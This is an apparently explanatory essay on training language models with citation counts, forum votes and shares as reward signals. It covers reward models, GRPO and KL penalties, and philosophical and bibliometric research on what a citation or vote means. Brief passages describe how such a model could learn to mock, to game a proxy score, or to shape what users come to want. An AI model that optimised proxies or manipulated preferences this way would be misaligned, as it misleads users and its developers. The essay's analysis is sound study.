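# Citations, upvotes and shares as reward signals for learning human values

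## How counts of citations and votes become a reward

Databases and websites publicly count citations, upvotes, likes and shares. Some AI developers now use the totals to train models to produce whatever a community cites, upvotes or shares. The theory is that the totals reflect what people endorse, meaning the views they accept as correct and the values they hold. A public count interpreted this way is an endorsement metric. If the theory holds, a model could learn a community's values from existing records, without anyone having to write those values down.

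Whether citations, votes and shares reflect human values depends mostly on why people cite, vote and share. It also depends on how developers process the counts before they reach the model, because each of the several steps discards some information.

### What the counts record

A citation is a reference in one scholarly work to another. Only the few, specialised people who write scholarly works can give one. Databases such as Google Scholar count how often each work appears in the reference lists of others. Every citation adds one to the count, whether the citing paper builds on the cited work or refutes it.

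On Reddit, a collection of user-run discussion boards, and Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, users vote posts up or down, and a post's net upvotes are its upvotes minus its downvotes. *What Is Reddit?*, an introduction to the site, gives the example of a post with 12 upvotes and 4 downvotes, which has a score of 8. A post with 508 upvotes and 500 downvotes would also have a score of 8, though its voters were almost evenly split. According to the same introduction, an upvote indicates that a user likes the content or at least thinks others should see it, which are two different judgments. Some boards disable downvotes, and even where they are available, people use them much less than upvotes.

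Sites also differ in who may vote. Stack Overflow, the programming site in the Stack Exchange network, long required users to have 15 reputation points to upvote and 125 to downvote, which they earned through their contributions. In late 2025 Stack Overflow (2025) announced "free votes" for users who had not yet earned the points. Nearly all votes in the archive predate this change and therefore come from people who had already earned some reputation on the site.

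A like is a single click that shows someone likes or supports a post. A share passes the post on to the sharer's followers. Anyone with an account can do either in a second, and many social networks have no dislike button.

### Why developers want them

The established way to teach a language model what people prefer is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Paid annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers train the model on thousands of these choices. The method takes advantage of the fact that judging is easier than writing, since many people can tell which of two poems is better but couldn't write either.

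Collecting human preference data well costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs a dollar or more, and sometimes over ten. A small contract with a data vendor might run for six weeks and cost about $500,000, and the buyer can expect to discard a good part of the early batches. Little of the resulting data is public. As of 2026, no open model had come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

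Public counts are abundant by comparison. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) built about 15 million comparisons from votes on Stack Exchange. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) built 720,341 from the citation counts of 2.1 million papers on the preprint server arXiv. At a dollar per comparison, paid annotators would have cost about $15 million for the forum comparisons and $720,000 for the citation ones, and probably no one could have hired enough people qualified to compare papers in physics and mathematics.

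Price can't be the whole explanation, because AI feedback is cheaper than human feedback. A developer can ask an existing AI model which of two answers is better, at a cost Lambert puts below one cent. As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human data as high in noise and low in bias, and AI feedback as low in noise and high in bias. An AI model's judgements are consistent, but so are its mistakes, and they pass into the new model. Public counts seem to provide human judgement at close to the price of AI judgement. However, Lambert's rule of thumb concerns annotators who follow written instructions. Nobody instructs the people who cite and upvote, so their errors may not cancel out.

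Tong and colleagues also consider a citation count better than a paid comparison because it captures something no single annotator could supply. The count grows out of long interaction among researchers rather than one individual's preference. Tong and colleagues appeal here to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that taste can have a standard and that competent critics set it when their verdicts agree.

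### From counts to preference pairs

A raw count makes a poor training target. A paper from 2015 has had ten more years to collect citations than a paper from 2025, and an excellent answer to an obscure question may get three votes while a joke on a busy board gets thousands. So developers compare similar items. Tong and colleagues pair papers by field and publication time, and label the one with significantly more citations as better. Wang and colleagues treat a forum post as the prompt, randomly draw two replies with different net upvotes, and label the one with more as better. Both methods produce preference pairs, each made up of two items and a label for which one to treat as better.

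The label is a single bit that marks which answer in a pair has the higher count. Unless the developers require a minimum gap, an answer with 9 votes beats one with 7 just as an answer with 900 would. Lambert points out that in paid comparisons the chosen answer is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. The same is true of pairs made from counts.

A paid annotator reads both texts before choosing between them. When counts are used instead, perhaps nobody has compared the two papers or even read both. Some people cited the first, others cited the second, and the developers made the comparison afterwards by checking which total was larger.

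### The reward model

The next step is to train a reward model, which learns from preference pairs to score new outputs. Developers usually take a language model and replace its last layer with one that produces a single number, r, for any text. The pairs only identify a winner and a loser, so developers usually use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, to relate r to those results.

It starts from the assumption that every item has a positive strength, p, and that the chance of A beating B is A's share of their combined strength, p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). A neural network more naturally produces scores that can be negative as well as positive, so developers write each strength as e raised to the power r. The formula then simplifies to

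P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If two answers have the same score, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A score gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance, a gap of 2 about 88%, and a gap of 3 about 95%.

For each pair, the training software computes the probability that the reward model's current scores assign to the item with the higher count. The penalty is minus the logarithm of that probability. It is about 0.31 if the model scores that item one point above the other, and about 1.31 if it scores it one point below. The software adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average penalty, typically in one pass through the data, because further passes tend to fit the model too closely to those particular pairs.

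The formula uses only the difference between scores. Scores of 3 and 2 give the same prediction as scores of 103 and 102, so the scores have no zero point. They can be used to predict which of two items would probably beat the other, but not whether people accept either one. In *Lecture 2* of the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature".

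A single score also loses a lot of information. In *Lecture 8* of the same course, Lambert lists what a reward model combines into one number even when the labels come from paid annotators: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the annotator's own psychology and culture. With public counts, the loss begins earlier, because the total merges everyone's reasons for voting or citing before any developer sees it.

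Some reward models compare items instead of scoring them individually. Tong and colleagues trained a language model that reads the titles and abstracts of two papers, writes out some reasoning, and names A or B. In training, it received a reward of 1 for naming the paper with more citations and 0 otherwise. Such comparisons can easily be turned into scores by comparing several items with each other and counting how often each one wins.

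### Training the second model

The second model is the one people are meant to use, for example to write answers or propose research ideas. Developers give it a prompt, the reward model scores its output, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the second model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This cycle repeats thousands of times or more.

Both research groups use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the model generates a group of outputs, and the algorithm compares each output's score with the group's average. Outputs above the average become more likely and outputs below it less likely, in proportion to their distance from the average divided by the group's spread. If four answers to one question score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the average is 3, so GRPO pushes the answer scoring 6 strongly upwards, pushes those scoring 1 and 2 downwards, and does not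 push the one scoring 3. Adding 100 to every score would change nothing. GRPO therefore reinforces the best answer in a group even when all the answers are bad.

In Tong and colleagues' method, the second model proposes several research ideas in response to the same paper, and the reward model compares each idea with every other. An idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. With eight ideas, there are 28 comparisons, and an idea that wins five of its seven gets a reward of about 0.71.

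If nothing held it back, this process could carry a model a long way from where it began, including into text that scores well and is of no use to anybody. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting model and charge the new one for drifting away from it. The quantity that training maximises becomes

average reward − β × drift,

where drift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how differently the two models spread their probabilities over possible outputs, and β sets how much reward a given amount of drift has to earn. Both groups include this penalty in their formulas. It is not universal: Lambert reports that many recipes for training models to reason now switch it off. In much of that work the reward comes from checking an answer against a known solution, so a high reward usually means a right answer. A predicted citation count has no such check behind it,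 which makes the penalty harder to do without.

### Predicting, ranking and producing

A developer can use a reward model trained on counts in three ways, and success in one is weak evidence about the others.

A model can predict which of two published papers will have more citations. Its predictions are checked against the real totals, so any clue that improves accuracy is legitimate. If fashionable topics attract citations regardless of the work's merit, a model that picks up on fashion will predict better. High accuracy shows that counts follow patterns a model can learn, but not whether those patterns have anything to do with endorsement.

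The prediction can also be used to rank existing work, such as a week's new preprints or the answers to a question. Mistakes can then affect later citations and votes, because readers tend to start at the top of a list and can only cite or upvote what they have seen. Best-of-N sampling is similar. A language model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Wang and colleagues describe this as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning. It doesn't change the language model's weights, but it does produce new text, so it lies somewhere between ranking and the third use.

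The third use is training a model to produce work that scores high. Tong and colleagues define a model's ability to generate ideas by how many citations those ideas can be expected to receive, but an idea the model has just written has no citations, so training uses the reward model's score instead. That score is a proxy (a measurable quantity used in place of the thing one wants) for the citation count, which is itself a proxy for endorsement.

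Suppose longer answers tend to get more upvotes on some forum, for reasons unrelated to their quality. A model that only predicts votes can use length as a clue without doing harm. A ranking built on its predictions will put long answers nearer the top, and a model trained to raise the predicted score will write longer answers.

This training ensures only that a model's outputs will tend to score higher than competing outputs under a reward model, which learned to predict which of two items had more citations or votes. Whether the model learns to value anything beyond that depends on what researchers mean when they cite a paper and what readers mean when they click.

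## What it means to endorse a view

A person who endorses a view accepts it as correct. They endorse a value when they hold it as their own, so that it gives them a reason to choose some things over others. People can endorse a view or value without saying so, and they cite, upvote and share many things they do not endorse.

Suppose a paper argues that the law should let people sell a kidney. A reader who endorses this view believes the law should allow such sales. Other responses could earn the paper just as many citations. A researcher might mention it because everyone in the field is discussing it, which shows attention to the paper. She might use its figures on transplant waiting lists, credit it with being the first to suggest a price, or enjoy the writing. She might even think it is very well argued and still find its conclusion repugnant.

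A researcher might cite a paper that defends kidney sales because she agrees with one of its claims, for instance that too many patients die waiting for a transplant. Most opponents of kidney sales also endorse that claim, so anyone who took her citation as support for the paper's conclusion could attribute to her the opposite of her view.

### Wanting and valuing

Values are harder to identify than beliefs because people often act on motives they would rather not have. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described this problem using levels of desire. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. When someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition.

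Frankfurt's main example is a group of drug addicts who all give in to the same craving. The unwilling addict hates the craving and wants to act on his desire to abstain. The wanton addict has never considered which desire he wants to act on. The willing addict is delighted with the addiction and would try to restore the craving if it faded. Counting doses would give the same result for all three, though only the willing addict endorses taking the drug. People who share infuriating posts probably also include some who are glad to spread the alarm, some who wish they could scroll past, and some who have never thought about it.

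A second-order volition need not be wise or moral, and Frankfurt allows that a person may form one capriciously. He also allows that one can ask whether the person wants to have that volition, and so on at each higher level. He answers that a decisive commitment to a desire settles the question at every level. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon observes that this wholehearted identification became the main concern of Frankfurt's later articles.

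Gary Watson's *Free Agency* (1975) distinguishes instead between desiring something and thinking it good. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash the opponent's face with the racquet. He gives this no value at all, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. More often, people do value what they want, but less than the strength of the desire would suggest. A desire can also affect someone's judgement while it lasts, so that they call its object good and regret having done so once they have calmed down. A person can easily cast a one-second vote in that state, and the vote would be sincere but a poor guide to what they value.

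The two accounts differ over what makes a value someone's own, but under both, a person can act intentionally without endorsing their motive.

### What choices reveal

Some economists have tried to do without such distinctions. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences in terms of choices, without referring to mental states. In the simplest version of this "revealed preference" approach, X counts as at least as good as Y for a person if they choose X from some set that also contains Y (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Preferences*, 2006).

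The same entry describes a dinner guest, Erna, who can have the last apple in the bowl for dessert or nothing. She politely takes nothing. If there had been an orange as well, she would have taken the apple. Her first choice seems to show that she prefers no fruit to an apple, but she likes apples and just doesn't want to take the last one. Votes and citations also depend on what else is available and what manners require. On a board without downvotes, for example, a reader who dislikes a post and one who has no opinion of it both leave no vote.

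Choices reflect beliefs as well as values. People choose a degree partly because of what they expect it to lead to, and an author may cite a paper because she thinks a reviewer expects it.

Hausman (2024), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, calls revealed preference theory "completely untenable" and holds that preferences are overall comparative judgements. Others reply that economists often have good reason to ignore what causes a choice, given what they are trying to explain. That defence works for a developer who only wants to predict which of two papers will collect more citations, but not for one who wants to learn a community's values, who must know what caused a citation to tell whether values influenced it.

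Tong and colleagues make both an informal and a formal case for citation counts. Informally, they claim that researchers are more likely to reuse and extend work that fits their shared taste, and that citations reflect this. This claim is empirical and might be false. Formally, they define scientific taste as the ability to recognise and propose papers with a high expected citation total, summed over all future years. By that definition, a scientist who consistently prefers profound papers that hardly anyone cites has poor taste, and no evidence could show otherwise. But their concern is research impact, so treating citations as a record of what researchers believe or value goes further than they do.

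*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that "preference" can mean a disposition to choose something, a liking for it, or a judgement that it is better all things considered. In each sense, a preference only ranks two options. People construct these rankings from their reasons and values, but even a perfect record of the rankings wouldn't show which reasons they used.

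The missing reasons matter for predicting how a reader would judge something new. Suppose a reader upvotes a short answer over a long one. If they disliked the long answer's padding, they might welcome a long answer without it, but if they were in a hurry, they might not. A model that writes new answers must constantly infer reasons like these.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a language model that could generate copyrighted stories. Most might say yes but still judge, all things considered, that nobody should build one. They don't reject preference data, though. When annotators compare answers for helpfulness or harmlessness, their choices are evidence about a stated standard. People who vote and cite don't all apply the same standard, and many aren't applying any standard.

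### Hard cases

When a biologist cites a statistics package, she is reporting that she used it and crediting its programmers. The citation also reflects a modest judgement of quality, since she presumably believes that the package calculates correctly, but the package contains no view for her to accept or reject.

An economist may think a paper is wrong but still cite it because it raised a question that the whole field now works on. He endorses the judgement that the question matters but rejects the paper's answer. His citation gives the paper credit, and anyone who read it as agreement would be mistaken about what he believes.

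Upvoting a well-argued post despite disagreeing with it is a better case for endorsement metrics. The voter endorses a standard of argument that the post meets but doesn't state. If most people on a forum voted this way, their votes would be almost useless for finding out which conclusions they accept, but a model could still learn from the votes what these people consider good reasoning.

Someone who shares a post to mock it rejects its view, and followers usually understand this. The sharer is being sincere, but the mockery is in the accompanying comment, which the share count leaves out.

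People can agree with a view silently, which leaves no endorsement to count. They are probably quieter about what seems obvious; if they were equally silent about everything, the missing endorsements would do little harm. Few readers upvote the advice to call an ambulance for a suspected heart attack, and authors rarely cite anyone for a fact that all their readers accept. In a preference pair, an obvious answer could therefore lose to a more surprising one that fewer people believe.

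### The argument in six assumptions

The case for training a model on an endorsement metric starts from single acts and ends with the model's behaviour. It rests on six assumptions:

1. The act is favourable. Its stance, meaning whether it is for, against or neutral towards its object, is positive.
2. The object is the view itself, rather than the data, the software, the prose or the author.
3. The act reflects the person's own judgement. They would have done the same without knowing who wrote the item or how many others had approved of it.
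4. The act is sincere. The person is not citing or voting in order to gain something.
5. Adding up such acts yields values worth learning.
6. The link between the count and endorsement survives when developers train a model to raise the count.

A count can be a useful statistical signal under much weaker conditions. Umbrella sales, for example, are a decent sign of rain even though buyers don't intend them as one. A count is a sign of endorsement if, when two items are compared, the one with the higher count is the more widely endorsed more often than chance would predict. Assumptions 1 to 4 can fail for many individual acts, provided the failures don't fall mainly on one kind of item.

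Suppose one paper has 100 citations and another has 60, and a tenth of the citations to each are hostile. The first then has 90 favourable citations and the second has 54, so the first still ranks higher. If half the citations to the first paper are hostile instead, it has only 50 favourable ones and falls behind the second paper's 54.

A signal requires only part of assumption 5. The total has to reflect what the group accepts, but the group's values need not be worth learning. A sociologist can measure the values of a cruel community without wanting anyone to adopt them. Assumption 6 applies only if someone trains a model to raise the count.

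A training target needs all six, although occasional failures of the first four are tolerable. The developer now has to justify the values as well as measure them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three reasons a developer might defer to other people's judgements. Those people may extend the developer's own views to new cases, provide evidence, or have the authority to decide.

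Extension doesn't apply to voters and authors who have never heard of the developer. Evidence can concern the facts or the community's opinions, but evidence that the community holds an opinion doesn't show that the opinion is good. On Coyne's account, authority requires a random or representative group and probably the developer's consent to be bound by it. A developer who relies on assumption 5 therefore has to argue, on grounds other than the number of votes, that the community tends to be right or that it is entitled to decide.

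Assumption 6 could fail even if the other five held for everything people have written so far. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a system can satisfy people's expressed preferences either by respecting their agency or by shaping what they come to want, and that their satisfaction isn't evidence of which happened. A model rewarded for upvotes could earn them either way, and nobody can tell from old votes on human posts which way it would use.

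### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

How much harm a failed assumption does depends largely on whether the resulting errors cancel out. Suppose each voter's error adds or removes one point at random, independently of everyone else's. The total will typically be off by about 10 points with 100 voters and about 100 points with 10,000, so the error falls from 10% of the number of voters to 1%. If instead one voter in ten adds a point because the post is funny, the total will be 10 points too high with 100 voters and 1,000 points too high with 10,000. This bias stays at 10% of the number of voters however many people vote.

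The same is true of preference pairs. If careful answers deserve to beat careless ones 80% of the time, but accidents reverse a fifth of the labels at random, careful answers win 68% of the labelled pairs (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between the scores shrinks from about 1.39 to 0.75. The reward model becomes less confident, but it still ranks careful answers higher, and a second model trained on its scores still learns to give careful answers.

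Errors that all lean one way don't average out. Suppose readers' real views would put a careful answer 0.5 points ahead of a mocking one, but people upvote mockery for fun, which adds a point to the mocking answer's score. That answer is now 0.5 points ahead, and the reward model correctly learns that it will win about 62% of the time. More data would only make that estimate more precise, and a model trained on this reward would learn to mock. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the more serious example that if most annotators are insensitive to certain kinds of discrimination, a system trained on their labels will almost certainly cause harm.

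Some errors distort the vote count of a single post but average out across many posts. If a lucky early upvote leads a thousand people to copy it, their votes add to the error instead of correcting it. But this can happen to any post, so a reward model that sees only the text can't learn to predict it. If the early votes go to famous authors, and famous authors tend to write about certain topics in a certain style, the model can learn to associate those topics and that style with upvotes.

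Developers also have to decide what counts as an error. According to Coyne, going with the majority may be defensible if the annotators are judging a matter of fact. But if the aim is to find out what a community thinks, disagreement is part of the answer. When a community splits 60 to 40, a preference pair that records only which item had more votes wrongly treats the 40% as noise.

The usual mathematical model of human choice assumes that people depart from their preferences only at random. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss a version called Boltzmann rationality, which reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula when there are two options. An option's score is βU, where U is its expected value to the person and β is how reliably the person chooses. At β = 0 people choose at random, and as β rises they choose the best option more often. But real people also depart from their preferences in consistent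 directions. For example, the wording of a choice or the first number they see can sway them.

A developer could try to learn people's biases and preferences together, but the data may not be enough to tell them apart. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that even a rule favouring simpler explanations can't exclude the absurd theory that people systematically act against their own preferences. Similarly, voters who value mockery could leave the same votes as voters who value careful answers but can't resist a joke.

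Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people use their limited time and attention sensibly, and giving more weight to decisions they have thought about for longer. This seems to favour citations over one-second clicks, although much of the thought behind a citation probably goes into the citing author's own paper. To tell values from biases, a developer needs evidence other than the counts, such as what authors write about the work they cite and the reasons voters give for their votes.

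## What a citation acknowledges

Since the 1960s, researchers have studied why scholars cite other work, largely because universities and funding bodies judge people by citation counts. Most wanted to know whether a citation shows that the cited work influenced the citing author. But a developer who treats citations as endorsements needs to know whether the author was responding to the view a work defends or to its data, methods or reputation.

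### Debt and persuasion

The sociologist Robert Merton saw citation as what scientists give in return for using each other's ideas. Scientists can securely claim a discovery as their own only by publishing it, which also lets others use it freely, provided they name the source. Scholars regard using a text without citing it as theft. In *The Matthew Effect in Science, II*, Merton (1988) argues that recognition from peers is the basic reward in science, and that money and promotion derive from it.

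In 1965, another sociologist, Norman Kaplan, had described citing as a custom. According to Nicolaisen's *Citation Analysis* (2007), Kaplan thought that professors passed it on to their students by word of mouth, and that its main function was to reaffirm the norms of science. One such norm is that findings belong to the whole community, so anyone who uses them owes credit to whoever contributed them.

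People can get ideas from someone they disagree with. Merton writes that a reference gives recognition to a claim whether it is "accepted or expressly rejected". A chemist who tests and refutes a rival's hypothesis still got it from the rival and has to cite the rival for it.

An idea can become so widely accepted that authors use it without citing anyone, which Merton calls "obliteration by incorporation." For example, physicists who use Planck's constant rarely cite Planck's papers. Their readers know where the constant came from, but these uses don't add to Planck's citation count.

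In 1977 Nigel Gilbert, also a sociologist, proposed instead that authors cite to persuade readers of their claims, so they tend to choose papers those readers already consider "important and correct". They may also cite a respected paper to benefit from its prestige, even if it has little to do with their own. In 1987 Bruno Latour suggested that many references might be wrong or irrelevant and there only for display. He added that this would be disastrous for the authors if readers found out.

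Gilbert also distinguished citing a paper from agreeing with it. In a passage that White (2014) quotes in *Disciplinarity and the Rhetoric*, he writes that authors show allegiance to the part of the scientific community that thinks the papers they cite deserve citation, whether "affirmative or negational". Members of such a group agree on which papers people should discuss but may disagree about which are right.

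On Gilbert's account, a citation is mainly evidence of what an author expects readers to respect. Citation counts could still be useful, because authors usually know their readers, and thousands of such guesses might together reflect a field's opinions well. But the guesses could all be wrong in the same way. If most people in a field privately doubt a famous theory but assume that everyone else believes it, they will keep citing it.

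Tests of the two accounts have had mixed results. The biologists Michael and Barbara MacRoberts read 15 papers in the history of genetics and identified the earlier research that had influenced each one. They estimated that the papers needed at least 719 references to cover these influences but had only 216, or 30%. Terrence Brooks asked 26 researchers at the University of Iowa about 900 of their references. Persuasion was the most common motive and giving credit the least important, though Nicolaisen relays a warning that the respondents almost certainly took "persuasion" to mean building a case, not manipulating readers.

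Other results count against the idea that authors cite mainly to impress. Henk Moed and Eugene Garfield reasoned that authors who did so would keep the authoritative references when they had room for only a few. But in the four scientific fields they examined, the share of authoritative works fell as reference lists got shorter.

Neither account makes agreement a condition of citing. Nicolaisen also reproduces a 1981 list of the assumptions behind citation analysis. The list includes that authors used the works they cite and that citations reflect merit, but not that authors agree with those works.

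### What the reviews found

Researchers have studied citing mainly by classifying the text around citations and by asking authors why they cite. Lutz Bornmann and Hans-Dieter Daniel reviewed studies of both kinds from the early 1960s to mid-2005. They concluded in 2008 that scholars cite for many reasons besides acknowledging an influence, and that some of these reasons are not scientific. In the studies they covered, up to half of citations were perfunctory, meaning they contributed nothing of substance, and up to 40% were meant to persuade. Even so, they didn't think motives were varied or random enough to make citation counts an unreliable measure of impact.

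*What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (Tahamtan and Bornmann, 2019) updated the review with 41 studies from 2006 to 2018. It came to the same conclusion about motives and added that only a small share of citations mark an important influence. Valenzuela and colleagues, for example, classed 14.6% of the citations they studied in computational linguistics as important, meaning that the citing paper used or extended the work in a meaningful way. The rest were incidental, meaning that the citing paper only listed the work as related or compared results with it. Zhu and colleagues put the share of important citations at 10.3% of 3,143 references.

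Even authors who make real use of a work may take something other than its main idea. Ramos and colleagues examined 212 papers citing two popular articles in ethnobotany, the study of how people use plants. Fewer than a fifth of the citations concerned the articles' main ideas. Others concerned the articles' quantitative techniques, and the largest group concerned neither.

Cristea and Naudet examined 120 papers citing a 2012 article by Leucht and colleagues, which had concluded that psychiatric drugs work about as well as drugs in general medicine. Of these papers, 60% cited the article for that conclusion and 53% cited it to justify the small or modest effect of some treatment, so some did both. A citation count can't separate the article's persuasiveness from its usefulness to anyone defending a modest result.

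Authors sometimes cite work incorrectly. *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias* (Bornmann and Leibel, 2025) collects estimates of how often citations contain errors, which range from faulty details in the reference list to works that don't support the statement attached to them. Most estimates fall between 10% and 20%. An author who cites a paper for a claim it doesn't make may sincerely believe the claim, but the citation still adds to the paper's count.

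Those who defend citation counts usually reply that such problems matter less when many citations are counted. Henry Small argued in 1987 that no single reference list is a complete record of influences, but that references could still indicate influence statistically. As with votes, this is true only if the errors don't favour one kind of paper. The argument also supports using citations only as a measure of influence.

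Bornmann and Leibel call a citation accurate to the extent that it reflects knowledge the citing author took from the cited work and used. By this definition, someone who borrows a method from a paper can cite it accurately while rejecting its conclusion. So even if every citation were perfectly accurate, a paper's citation count would not show how many citing authors agreed with its conclusion.

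### Asking the authors

Outsiders who classify citations can easily miss an influence that the author didn't mention. They also often misjudge why the author cited a paper. Willett found only limited agreement between authors' reasons for citing and the reasons independent readers inferred. For *How status of research papers affects the way they are read* (2022), Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues therefore asked authors directly, in by far the largest survey of its kind.

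In early 2018, Teplitskiy and colleagues emailed 63,049 corresponding authors of papers published in 2015 and asked each about two references in their paper. They chose the first reference at random from works published in 2000, 2005 or 2010, making sure to cover every level of citation. The works came mainly from 15 fields, including oncology, economics, linguistics, and the history and philosophy of science. About 15% of the authors finished the survey, and 9,380 of them supplied data on 17,154 references.

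The main question was "How much did this reference influence the research choices in your paper?" Authors answered on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Rating | Influence | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very minor | The paper would have been very similar without the reference |
| 2 | Minor | It influenced a small part, such as a sentence in the discussion |
| 3 | Moderate | It influenced an important part, such as an additional analysis |
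| 4 | Major | It influenced a core part, such as the choice of theory or method |
| 5 | Very major | It motivated the entire project |

Excluding self-citations, 54% of references were rated 1 or 2, and only 17.6% were rated 4 or 5. The 17.6% is fairly close to the 10% to 15% that other researchers had found by classifying texts, even though the fields and definitions differed.

References to highly cited papers were more likely to have had a major influence. The estimated chance of a major or very major influence was 6.2% if the cited work had one citation, 15.6% if it had 1,000, and 20.6% if it had 10,000. These estimates adjust for differences between authors, some of whom rate everything generously.

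When one paper has far more citations than another, each of its citations is also more likely to reflect major influence, so the count understates the difference in influence between them. In many fields, the chance that a citation reflects major influence hardly changes between 0 and 100 citations, a range that probably includes most papers. Teplitskiy and colleagues conclude that the count is a reasonable proxy for influence within that range. Their result supports Bornmann and Daniel's defence better than a general appeal to large numbers does, because it shows the direction of the error.

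Survey respondents may have misremembered what influenced them, and most of those invited didn't take part. Teplitskiy and colleagues also favoured fields where citation metrics matter a great deal, and they didn't separate favourable citations from critical ones.

### Showing authors the count

The survey included an experiment. At the start, about 15% of the authors, chosen at random, saw the reference's citation count and its rank among papers from the same field and year. All the authors then rated the reference against others in its field on a percentile scale, where 50 meant a typical paper.

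For papers in the less-cited half of their field, seeing the citation count lowered ratings of overall quality by about 3 points, novelty and significance by about 4 each, and generalisability by about 5. Ratings of papers in the more-cited half did not change substantially. The effects were small, at 0.15 to 0.23 standard deviations, but these authors had already chosen to cite the papers, and many probably had some idea of how well known the papers were. Someone meeting a paper for the first time might react more strongly.

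Validity, the rating closest to whether a paper is right, fell by only about 2 points, which could be chance. That drop was too similar to the drops in the other ratings to show that researchers treat validity differently, but Teplitskiy and colleagues offer two explanations for why they might. Researchers may judge validity by firm methodological standards and so ignore popularity. Or they may think a citation count is weak evidence that a paper is valid, which would suggest that being right doesn't earn many citations. The second explanation would count against treating citations as endorsements, since the people who give them wouldn't interpret them that way.

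*Status drives how we cite* (2020), an earlier version of the study, introduced the term "double status effect" to describe how a paper's status affects both how often people cite it and how much those citations mean. Authors tended to discover highly cited papers earlier in their projects, when they could still change their plans, and more often through colleagues or talks. They also knew the contents of these papers better. References that authors found while drafting a paper scored about one point lower for influence on the five-point scale than those they knew before starting.

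The experiment supports only one step in this process, that a low citation count lowers readers' opinion of a paper. The evidence for the other steps is correlational, and it would look much the same if good papers attracted more citations and closer reading. The 2020 version cautions against attributing the pattern to quality alone. The 2022 version is more cautious about the role of status and suggests that differences in quality remain the key factor, which fits the small effects better. In either case, a paper's new citations partly reflect the citations it already had.

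### Influence without agreement

The survey's scale applies equally to a paper that introduces a statistical method and one that defends a moral position. Suppose a biologist chooses a method because of the paper that introduced it, and rates the paper 4. Like someone who cites a statistics package, she presumably believes the method works. That is the paper's central claim, so her citation is good evidence that she accepts it.

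Suppose a philosopher reads a paper defending kidney sales and spends two years writing a refutation. He gives the paper a 5, because it motivated his whole project. A colleague who has always supported kidney sales mentions the same paper in a footnote and gives it a 1, because she would have written much the same article without it. The higher rating comes from the philosopher who disagrees with the paper, so the ratings don't measure agreement.

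Influence is therefore closest to agreement when authors have to rely on what they cite, as they do with methods, data and established findings. They seldom say that they agree. Liu and colleagues examined 228 sentences citing John O'Keefe, who shared the 2014 Nobel Prize for discovering brain cells that respond to an animal's location. They classified 204 as neutral, 24 as positive and none as negative. In 90 of the neutral sentences, the citing authors built on O'Keefe's theories or experiments, which suggests that they accepted them.

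Citations of this kind can teach a model which methods and findings researchers trust. They reveal much less about what researchers value. Works of moral argument state values openly, but an author can build on one by opposing it.

### Citing views in philosophy and the humanities

The limited research on philosophy and the humanities mostly suggests that citations there are no better a record of what scholars believe, even though works in these fields state views more often. According to Bornmann and Leibel, Sula and Miller found that philosophers tend to engage critically with the works they cite, while linguists more often cite in support. In Lin's study of 25,617 citations in 360 papers from six disciplines in Taiwan, historians criticised cited works more than most, but they also had the highest share of perfunctory citations in the humanities, at 52.2%.

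Chang examined how 908 papers cited *Little Science, Big Science*, a 1960s book in which Derek de Solla Price combined statistics on the growth of science with his opinions about it. In the social sciences and humanities, 14.5% of the citations referred to Price's views, compared with 10.9% in the natural sciences. Papers in both groups more often cited the book as evidence for their own claims. An author who reports Price's view does not necessarily share it.

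Harwood interviewed six sociologists and six computer scientists about the references in their recent work. The sociologists said that 46.2% of their citations helped to set out different viewpoints or show how someone's viewpoint had developed, compared with 24.8% for the computer scientists. The sociologists criticised the cited work in 17.2% of their citations, and the computer scientists in fewer than 1%. Twelve people are too few to represent two disciplines, but the difference makes sense, because a sociologist often has to describe several rival positions before defending one, and cites each of them.

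Authors can also borrow a thinker's vocabulary without engaging much with the theory behind it. Sieweke studied 352 papers in management and organisation studies that cited the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. At least half of the papers that used his main concepts, such as "habitus" and "social capital", did so only in a limited way.

In moral philosophy, a citation count may reflect how much people argue about a position more than how many hold it. A clever defence of a shocking conclusion gives philosophers more to answer than a defence of what nearly everyone believes, so it may well be cited more. In that case, a model that treated more citations as a sign of more agreement would learn to prefer the conclusion most philosophers reject.

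## Citations that disagree

Hostile citations also raise a paper's citation count, but they do little harm to a ranking if they are few or evenly spread across papers. Estimates of how often authors dispute the work they cite range from about one citing sentence in 300 to nearly one citation in five.

### Disputes in immunology

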